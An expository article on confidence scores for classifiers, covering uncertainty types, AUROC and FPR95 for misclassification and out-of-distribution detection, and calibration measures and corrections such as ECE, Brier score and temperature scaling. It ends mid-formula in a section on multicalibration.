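# Calibrating AI models' confidence and detecting predictions that should not be trusted

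## Confidence scores, untrustworthy predictions and the rates that judge a warning

A confidence score is a number attached to an AI model's prediction, meant to be higher when the prediction is more trustworthy. People use the score to decide whether to act on a prediction, check it, or discard it. A hospital might accept a diagnostic model's reading of a scan when the score is high and give the remaining scans to doctors. This works only if bad predictions get low scores, and often they do not. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that classifiers often "fail silently", giving badly wrong answers with high confidence.

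Several lines of research address this problem. Calibration aims to make the score match the model's real success rate. Selective prediction uses the score to choose which inputs the model should answer. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs that come from a different source than the training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution.

### From logits to a label

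Take a classifier that a developer has trained on photographs to tell cats, dogs and horses apart. For each photograph it outputs three raw class scores, which practitioners call logits. Suppose that one photograph yields 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.0 for horse. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one. With z_k for the logit of class k, it computes

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)),

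which here gives 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for horse. The label is the class with the largest value, so the classifier outputs "cat". The value itself, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and most of the literature uses it as the baseline confidence score.

A confidence score can be something other than a softmax probability, such as the largest logit. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) adds a separate output to the network that gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. During training, a low score mixes the correct answer into the network's prediction but adds a penalty to the loss, so low scores reduce the total loss only on inputs that the network would otherwise get wrong.

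Two properties of the softmax explain why its output can mislead. First, the exponential function grows fast, so raising the cat logit from 3.0 to 5.0 lifts the MSP from 0.84 to 0.98. Second, the outputs must sum to 1 over the classes the developer chose. A classifier with only the classes cat, dog and horse must therefore divide all the probability among them even when the photograph shows an airplane. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average MSP of 91%.

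### Three reasons to distrust a prediction

The label "cat" may be unreliable because the photograph is ambiguous. It may show a cat and a dog together, or an animal too blurred to identify. The model may also have learned the task badly. For example, if the training set held only a few dozen horses, all in open fields, the model may label a horse in a stable "cat". Or the photograph may be of a kind that the model never saw in training, such as the airplane, for which every available label is wrong.

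Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, named these three cases data uncertainty, model uncertainty and distributional uncertainty. They wanted to distinguish them because each calls for a different response. More training data reduces model uncertainty but doesn't help with a blurred photograph, and a developer can learn from a run of airplanes which new data to collect.

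Most of the field instead uses two categories. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, explain the difference by imagining someone who knows the true probability of every label for a given input. That person would have no epistemic uncertainty but still could not be sure of the outcome, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. The ambiguous photograph is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, and the badly learned horse is an example of epistemic uncertainty. The airplane does not clearly fit either category. Bayesian accounts, which treat the model's parameters as uncertain quantities, classify it as epistemic, and Malinin and Gales objected to that classification.

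According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), the two terms became popular in machine learning after work by Yarin Gal, Alex Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017, and the most widely used definitions come from information theory. They start from a collection of plausible models, each with its own parameters Θ and its own softmax output p. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: zero when one label has all the probability, log 2 when two labels share it equally. The decomposition is

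H(average of p) = average of H(p) + I(Y; Θ).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information between the label Y and the parameters, is the epistemic part, and it grows as the models disagree more. If two models both give cat and dog 50% each, the total is log 2 and all of it is aleatoric. If one model is certain of cat and the other of dog, their average is still 50% each and the total is still log 2, but all of it is epistemic. Anyone who sees only the averaged output cannot tell these two cases apart.

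Researchers dispute the concepts behind this arithmetic. *Position* (2025), a critique that centres on language-model agents, considers two models that are certain of opposite answers. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as disagreement between models, it is at its maximum here. Other researchers define it by how many models could still explain the data, and they would put it close to zero because only two remain.

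Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on how the problem is set up. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer with a full physical description of a coin could predict its toss better than chance, even though the toss looks aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further, with a proof that constructs a case where one hidden yes-or-no fact determines the label. No amount of data from the deployment distribution gives any information about that fact, but a single observation obtained another way reveals it. The uncertainty is therefore not aleatoric, but more of the usual data does not remove it, so whether uncertainty is reducible depends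 on what kind of data one can collect.

The scheme has the most trouble with unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers a training set of cats, dogs and horses that grows without limit. The plausible models converge on one, so their disagreement vanishes, and by the formula so does epistemic uncertainty, even though an airplane would still be unfamiliar. To illustrate this, the team trained a Bayesian final layer to separate three classes of image. As the training data grew, the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching an ordinary model with fixed parameters. *Position* (2026), which argues for modelling inputs and labels together, cites an experiment that is an equal problem for the scheme, in which measures labelled aleatoric detected out-of-distribution inputs better than measures labelled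 epistemic.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" still help in choosing a remedy, such as a better photograph for aleatoric uncertainty or more training data for epistemic uncertainty. They are imprecise names for measured quantities, and readers can learn little from a figure that a software package labels "epistemic" until they have seen the formula behind it.

### The right value and the right order

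People want two separate things from a confidence score. First, it should be calibrated, meaning that 80% of all predictions with a score of 0.80 are correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy. Second, good predictions should score higher than bad ones, whatever the values are.

A score can be well calibrated without separating correct predictions from wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose that the classifier is right on 70% of its photographs, and the developer gives every prediction a score of 0.70. The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting, since right and wrong answers get the same score. Now suppose that every correct prediction gets 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. A threshold between the two values separates them perfectly, but 0.98 is far too high for predictions that are always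 wrong.

Real methods show milder versions of the same split. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained image networks with several techniques that improve calibration, then checked how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, a technique called focal loss cut one network's ECE from 15.0% to 5.7%. The chance that a random correct prediction outscored a random wrong one barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.6%. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class version, label smoothing, which trains the network towards softened targets, lowered that chance from 90.1% to 81.4%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse separation to such techniques lowering confidence across all predictions. This brings average confidence closer to average accuracy but narrows the gap in confidence between correct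 and wrong predictions.

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant after training, had almost no effect on the order of the scores. For one CIFAR-10 network, the chance went from 90.8% to 89.2% when the team chose the constant on held-out data, and to 90.9% when they chose it on the test data. This is as expected, since the adjustment moves nearly all scores in the same direction.

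Hendrycks and Gimpel had found the opposite pattern. They concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct measures of confidence but work well for comparing predictions. Their CIFAR-10 classifier's wrong answers had an average MSP of 80%, yet a random correct answer outscored a random wrong one 93% of the time. The 80% average is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it looks, because even a calibrated classifier is wrong on one in five predictions made with 80% confidence. The 91% confidence on random noise is stronger evidence, because no digit is the right answer there.

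### True positives, false positives and the area under the curve

To judge the order, a tester needs a set of inputs already sorted into trustworthy and untrustworthy. Call the trustworthy ones positive, and accept every input whose score reaches some threshold. Two rates then describe the result:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of trustworthy inputs that the threshold accepts.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of untrustworthy inputs that it wrongly accepts.

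Suppose five trustworthy inputs have scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and three untrustworthy ones have scores of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.30. If we accept every input that scores at least 0.70, we accept four of the five trustworthy inputs, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, and one of the three untrustworthy ones, a false positive rate (FPR) of 33%. Changing the threshold can change both rates.

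| Accept scores from | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 40% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 33% |
| 0.65 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. With a good score, the curve rises steeply at the left because most of the trustworthy inputs are accepted before many of the others. The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. In the example, the curve's height is 40% over the first third of the horizontal axis, 80% over the middle third and 100% over the last, so the area is (0.4 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.73.

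AUROC is also the probability that a random trustworthy input scores above a random untrustworthy one, with ties counting as half. The comparison of right and wrong answers above relied on this interpretation. The example has 5 × 3 = 15 pairs. The trustworthy inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 each score above all three untrustworthy ones, those at 0.80 and 0.70 each score above two, and the one at 0.60 scores above only the one at 0.30. So 11 of the 15 pairs are in the right order, which again gives 0.73. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

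Hendrycks and Gimpel chose AUROC partly because plain accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. A detector that always gives the more common verdict would score high accuracy. AUROC also doesn't require choosing a threshold. Anyone who deploys the model must choose one, though, so many papers also report a figure for a single threshold. One such figure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of trustworthy inputs, and lower is better. With only five trustworthy inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, which lowers the threshold to 0.60 and gives an FPR95 of 67%.

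A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a bad FPR95. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough grading scale, which they called debatable, on which an AUROC above 90% is excellent. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) tested the MSP of a CIFAR-10 classifier against cropped images from another collection and reported an AUROC of 95.3%. Yet the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 34.7% of the cropped images. The paper's own method, ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before scoring it, raised the AUROC to 99.1% and lowered the FPR95 to 4.3%.

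Neither AUROC nor FPR95 determines the other. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, Liang and colleagues obtained nearly identical AUROCs for the MSP on cropped photographs (83.0%) and on uniform random noise (83.2%), but FPR95 was 68% for the photographs and 88% for the noise. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring few percent of the trustworthy inputs, and it measures what an operator needs to know only if the operator is willing to reject one trustworthy input in twenty. Neither measure reflects how common untrustworthy inputs are, because both are computed from rates within the trustworthy and untrustworthy groups separately.

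### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

The literature uses "untrustworthy" in two senses. In misclassification detection, which some researchers call failure prediction, all the test inputs come from the same source as the training data, and the untrustworthy ones are those that the model labels wrongly. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the untrustworthy inputs are those from a different source.

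Hendrycks and Gimpel studied the two tasks together and gave both the test procedure that most later papers follow. For misclassification, the tester runs the classifier on its own test set, splits the predictions into right and wrong, and computes the AUROC of the score between the two groups. For OOD detection, the tester uses the same test set as the familiar group and an existing dataset with different content as the unfamiliar one. For CIFAR-10, they used scene photographs from the SUN collection, for example. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and notes that earlier anomaly detection work had often relied on low-quality or proprietary data.

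The two tasks classify some inputs differently. A cat photo that the classifier in the running example labels "dog" counts as untrustworthy in misclassification detection, but as trustworthy in OOD detection because it is a familiar kind of photo. The airplane photo counts as untrustworthy in OOD detection and is not part of the misclassification test.

An extension of the worked example shows that changing the confidence scores can improve misclassification detection while worsening OOD detection. Suppose the five trustworthy inputs are correctly labelled animals, the three untrustworthy ones are airplanes, and we add two mislabelled animals with scores 0.75 and 0.40. Misclassification detection compares the five correct answers with the two wrong ones, and 8 of 10 pairs are in the right order, an AUROC of 0.80. OOD detection compares all seven animals with the three airplanes, and 14 of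 21 pairs are in the right order, an AUROC of 0.67. Lowering the scores of both mislabelled animals to 0.10 raises the misclassification AUROC to a perfect 1, but reduces the OOD result to 11 of 21 pairs, or 0.52, which is close to guessing. AUROCs from the two tasks are not comparable, even when they are equal, because the tasks compare different groups of inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same gap in a model trained to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles. The MSP separated the model's correct tags from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 96%, but separated newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 61%. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that the MSP led anyone to trust wrong tags. Weblog sentences resemble newspaper prose, so the tagger may handle many of them correctly, but OOD detection counts every accepted weblog word as an error. By contrast,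 any label an animal classifier gives to a picture of an airplane will be wrong.

What counts as unfamiliar depends on how researchers define it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats apples and mountains as OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because they belong to none of its ten classes, but treats a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for network-shaped data, notes that other tests would treat an example of a known class from a new domain as OOD. Benchmarks also separate near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it.

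The MSP can, to a degree, detect both errors on familiar inputs and inputs that are unfamiliar. DeVries and Taylor even used misclassified familiar images as a stand-in for unfamiliar ones when setting the threshold of an OOD detector. But methods tuned for unfamiliar inputs tend to be worse at detecting errors. Zhu and colleagues found that ODIN lowered the AUROC for spotting a CIFAR-100 network's mistakes from 84.9% to 69.0%, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes the same tendency across recent studies. Zhu and colleagues explain that errors concentrate in the region between classes, where two labels are about equally likely. Unfamiliar inputs can lie there too, but they can also lie far beyond a class, in the direction away from the other classes, where the MSP is high. A rule that rejects inputs between classes misses these distant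 inputs, while a rule that rejects inputs far from the training data misses many ordinary errors.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about an input's label is a different quantity from uncertainty about where the input came from. Many photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, contain more than one of the listed objects, so a classifier's uncertainty about the label is justified even though it trained on similar pictures. Scores based on that uncertainty separated these photographs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

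The choice of task can therefore decide which model looks better. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an image network on CIFAR-100, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix copy was slightly more accurate and better at flagging handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but worse at ranking its own mistakes below its correct predictions. They propose using two scores, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the predicted label is right, and accepting a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold. The standard copy did better when judged this way. Adding the second score helped clearly against far-OOD inputs but very little against near-OOD inputs, which are the hardest cases.

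### Which class is positive

The definitions above treat trustworthy inputs as positive. Many papers instead treat what they want to detect, the error or the unfamiliar input, as positive. This doesn't change AUROC as long as the tester also reverses the score, so that high values go with the new positive class. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, if S is the score of a good input and E the score of a bad one, then S > E exactly when −E > −S, so the worked example still has 11 of 15 pairs in order. A tester who swaps the classes but forgets to reverse the score gets 4 of 15, or 0.27.

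FPR95 does change when untrustworthy inputs become the positive class. The threshold must then catch 95% of them, which in the example means all three. This rejects every input scoring 0.85 or lower, including three of the five trustworthy ones, so FPR95 is 60% instead of 67%. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since the first version depends on the lowest-scoring trustworthy inputs and the reversed version on the highest-scoring untrustworthy ones. If the lowest trustworthy score had been 0.20 instead of 0.60, the first version would have given 100% and the reversed version would still have given 60%.

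Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, traced both versions through the OOD literature and found papers that cite one another but switch between versions without saying so. Liang and colleagues treated in-distribution images as positive in 2017, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive. *What Information Matters?* (2026) describes FPR95 as the rate at which in-distribution samples are mistaken for OOD, the reverse of Liang's definition. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, calls OOD samples positive but measures FPR95 at the point where 95% of the in-distribution data is correctly classified, which is the threshold for treating in-distribution samples as positive.

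Before comparing two FPR95 figures, a reader needs to know which group the 95% refers to in each. In papers like the last one, the label "positive" is not enough to identify the group, and the only reliable way to tell is to check the sentence or code that sets the threshold.

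## Calibration, or making stated confidence match how often the model is right

Calibration requires that 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.80 be correct, and likewise at every other score. To state this formally, let Ŷ be the label a model predicts, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind much of today's research on the subject, defines perfect calibration as

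P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is defined for groups of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so only a score of 0 or 1 could match it perfectly, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Calibration is also defined for a particular source of inputs, so a model that is calibrated on one source may not be on another.

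### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Testers cannot check calibration directly, because a network's confidence scores vary continuously and few inputs share exactly the same one. Instead, they sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few inputs.

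ECE takes bin size into account. With n predictions in total and |B_m| of them in bin m,

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy of B_m − average confidence of B_m|.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
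| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09, which means the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by nine percentage points on average. Most of that gap comes from the highest-confidence predictions.

ECE has the same loophole shown earlier with the constant score of 0.70. Replacing every score here with 0.72, the model's overall accuracy, would reduce the ECE to zero.

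### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss avoid this problem because both reward a model for giving higher confidence to right predictions than to wrong ones. In their simplest form, they compare each confidence score c with the outcome y, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)². Log loss is the average of −log(c) over right predictions and −log(1 − c) over wrong ones, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. With several classes, the Brier score usually compares all the predicted probabilities with the true label, and log loss is usually −log of the probability the model gave the true class.

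The table shows the results of applying the simple versions to the 100 predictions with three sets of scores: the original scores, 0.72 for every prediction, and each group's accuracy for the predictions in that group.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.2045 | 0.643 |
| 0.72 for every prediction | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.593 |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 | 0 | 0.1925 | 0.571 |

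The last two rows have the same ECE, but the last row has a better Brier score and log loss. The original scores do worse than the constant on both of these measures, so here the harm from overconfidence outweighed the benefit of giving different predictions different scores.

The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. In the first row this is 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.05² = 0.012, which is exactly the difference between the Brier scores in the first and last rows. The second part, the remaining 0.1925, depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate, with no improvement in calibration, so *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports it alongside ECE.

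### How the choice of bins changes ECE

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose that 16 of the 20 predictions at 0.55 had been right instead of 11. The model would then be underconfident in that group and overconfident in the other two, and the ECE over three bins would be 0.14. Putting all the predictions in one bin would give an average confidence of 0.81, an accuracy of 0.77, and an ECE of only 0.04, because the errors partly cancel. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the calibration error but never raise it.

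Test sets are limited, so narrow bins hold few predictions and give noisy accuracy estimates. If the original 100 scores differed slightly and each prediction had its own bin, every bin's accuracy would be 0 or 1, and the ECE would rise from 0.09 to about 0.33 with no real change in the model. The formula in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* implies that once bins are narrow enough to reveal an error, using four times as many bins requires about twice as much data to detect it equally well.

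The noise also pushes the estimate upwards, because chance gaps in either direction count as error. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) simulated models whose true calibration was known and found that this bias was worse for better calibrated ones. That makes it hard to tell how much a correction has helped. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can reliably recover the exact error, at least in its squared form, without assumptions about the data.

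The choice of bins affects some results more than others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked a language model, GPT-5.2, to state its confidence on multiple-choice questions. Most of the stated confidences were round numbers such as 95 or 100, and going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to 13% of its value. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), by contrast, the ranking of calibration methods stayed the same from 20 bins to 50. Segmentation models label every pixel, so their bins hold far more predictions, which probably explains the stability. Many researchers now use bins with equal numbers of predictions instead of equal widths. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to ECE, describes this approach as less biased. A small difference in ECE between two models still means little if the papers reporting it used different bins.

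### Four ways to correct a model's confidence

The standard methods learn a correction to the trained network's scores without changing the network itself. Fitting the correction requires labelled examples that the network did not train on, because deep networks often label nearly all their training examples correctly, which would make high confidence look justified. The methods also assume that these held-out examples come from the same source as the inputs the model will later receive.

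Histogram binning is the simplest method. The developer sorts the held-out predictions into bins by confidence, computes the share that were right in each bin, and uses that share as the score for every later prediction that falls in the same bin. In the worked example, 0.95 becomes 0.80, 0.75 becomes 0.70 and 0.55 stays the same. The method can correct any pattern of error, but bins with few examples give unreliable values, and all predictions in a bin get the same score.

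Isotonic regression also replaces scores with a series of steps, but the fitting procedure chooses the boundaries of the steps as well as their heights. It minimizes the squared error on the held-out data while never giving a higher original score a lower corrected one. In the worked example it gives the same values as histogram binning, because accuracy already rises with confidence. If only 15 of the 30 predictions at 0.75 had been right, their accuracy would be 0.50, lower than the 0.55 of the group below. Isotonic regression would then merge the two groups and give all 50 predictions a score of 26/50, or 0.52.

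Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for an older type of classifier, assumes a fixed shape for the correction. For a yes-or-no classifier with a single logit z, the corrected probability of "yes" is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b))).

The developer chooses a and b to minimize log loss on the held-out data. The number a stretches or shrinks the logits, and b shifts them towards one of the two answers. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88. Fitting two numbers takes little data, but they can only correct distortions that consist of stretching, shrinking or shifting the logits.

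Temperature scaling simplifies this further and extends it to any number of classes. It divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The developer again chooses T by minimizing log loss on the held-out data. For example, if the logits are (4, 2, 0), then at T = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the softmax gives the top class exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.87. At T = 2 the logits become (2, 1, 0) and the top class gets 0.67. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so T = 0.5 gives 0.98. The largest logit remains the largest at any temperature, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same.

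When there are several classes, histogram binning and isotonic regression correct each class's probability separately, then rescale the results to sum to one. This can give a different class the largest probability, which changes the predicted label. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, this tended to reduce accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) confirm in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that corrections that only rescale scores rarely change their order.

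### The overconfident networks of 2017

Research from 2005 found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues later found that this was no longer true of the much larger networks of their own time. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network from the 1990s had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet, a type of deep image network, was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%. Its confidence was well above its accuracy.

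They then varied the networks' design and training. ECE rose as networks became deeper or wider. It also rose with batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training, and fell with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They offered an explanation but did not claim to have proved it. These networks are trained to minimize log loss, and once a network labels almost all its training examples correctly, it can reduce that loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them got worse.

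The corrections worked well, as these ECE figures from the paper show:

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 110 | 16.5% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet 5 | 4.9% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 5.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| News articles, DAN 3 | 8.0% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

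Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, usually did better on images than methods that fit many more. Matrix scaling, which fits a parameter for every pair of classes, overfitted the held-out data so badly that it raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%. Temperature scaling is still a strong baseline, though no longer the best method. In a comparison of about twenty correction methods across many networks, *h-calibration* (2025) reports an average calibration error of 0.076 before correction, 0.047 with histogram binning, 0.033 with isotonic regression and 0.018 with temperature scaling. A method that fits smooth curves reached 0.011, and the paper's own method reached 0.0075.

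### Newer networks are often underconfident

The 2017 result does not describe today's image models. In 2021, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most recent models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets use. They suspected that architecture was a major reason, since neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference.

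In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found all three underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer labelled 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, which made ConvNeXt the slightly better calibrated of the two.

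*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger error for a later version of EVA. They fitted a temperature on half of ImageNet's validation images and tested it on the other half, where ECE fell from 0.262 to 0.030. They say little about the direction of the original error, but it must have been mostly underconfidence, because overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the model's error rate, and a leading ImageNet model is wrong on far fewer than 26% of images.

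Results on ImageNet also may not carry over to other fields. Hekler and colleagues adapted old and new networks to four sets of biomedical images, and in every case the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, regardless of generation. A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's age or accuracy whether its confidence is too high or too low, and has to measure its calibration on the intended task.

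### When the data change after calibration

All of these improvements were measured on data from the same source as the held-out examples. Deployed models often receive data from different conditions, such as a new scanner, a different hospital or worse weather. Researchers call this dataset shift.

Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. This worsens the calibration of an overconfident model but can improve that of an underconfident one. Hekler and colleagues observed both effects on a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set. The expected calibration error (ECE) of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051, and that of newer ones fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

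For the same reason, a correction can make calibration worse. Temperature scaling removes underconfidence on clean images by raising the scores, but the raised scores are too high on badly corrupted images. At the two highest of five corruption levels, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. In other cases the correction has almost no effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, fitted temperatures on clear images. For one model tested under heavy simulated cloud, the ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it.

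Some methods hold up better when the data shift. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, including changes of scanner in mammography and of location in wildlife photographs. For single models, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out data used to fit the correction. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shift, but the addition often worsened calibration on unshifted data.

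Models that the team fine-tuned from foundation models, which had been pretrained on very large datasets, were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. Averaging the outputs of three models improved calibration further, and under shift it worked best when each model had its own temperature before averaging. However, the texture images often made calibration worse for these groups of models, so advice that works for a single model may not work for several combined.

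*TrustMix* (2026) proposes a correction that needs only data from the original source. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images with the heaviest standard corruptions, it had the lowest or joint-lowest ECE, but its log loss was sometimes worse than other methods'. These corruptions are artificial, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on artificial shifts do not always hold for natural ones. For now, knowing whether a model remains calibrated after a shift requires testing it on labelled examples from the new source.

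### Rare classes and subgroups

Even without any shift, a good overall ECE can hide poor calibration on one class. Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and horses labels 950 photographs "cat" and 50 "horse", all with a confidence of 0.90. If 880 of the "cat" labels and 20 of the "horse" labels are correct, overall accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero. But only 40% of the "horse" labels are correct. The slight underconfidence on the 950 "cat" labels cancels out the large overconfidence on the 50 "horse" labels. If the rare class is a dangerous disease, its scores may matter most.

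The problem arises because the usual definition uses only the predicted label's score and pools all the labels. Lane distinguishes two stricter definitions. Class-wise calibration requires the probability for each class to be right separately. For example, of all photographs given a 30% probability of "horse", 30% must show a horse, whether or not "horse" was the predicted label. Full multiclass calibration requires the entire set of probabilities to be right at once. It matters when a decision depends on an unlikely but serious outcome, though testing it takes far more data.

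Class-wise ECE can miss poor calibration in rare classes. Most photographs contain no horse and rightly get a probability near zero for it, so the average error for "horse" can be small even if the few high probabilities are badly wrong. This may partly explain why two of the models in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) had lower ECE for species with fewer recordings. Two others showed larger differences in calibration between common and rare species. It helps to check reliability diagrams for rare classes as well as their ECE.

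Similar errors can go unnoticed in any subgroup, such as patients of a certain age or comments that mention a certain religion. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) computes ECE within each subgroup and reports the worst result. Dividing by the size of the subgroup is essential, because dividing by the size of the whole dataset makes errors in small subgroups look negligible. In the example above, the error on "horse" predictions is 0.50 within the group, but only 0.025 when spread over all 1,000 photographs.

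Calibrating a few broad groups may not be enough either. Imagine a community where half the people have a 70% chance of repaying a loan and the other half a 10% chance. A bank that gives everyone there a score of 0.40 is perfectly calibrated for the community, but it underrates every reliable borrower in it. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to prevent this. Given a collection of groups, which may overlap, it requires that for every group S and every score v,

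|v − average true probability among members of S with score v| ≤ α,

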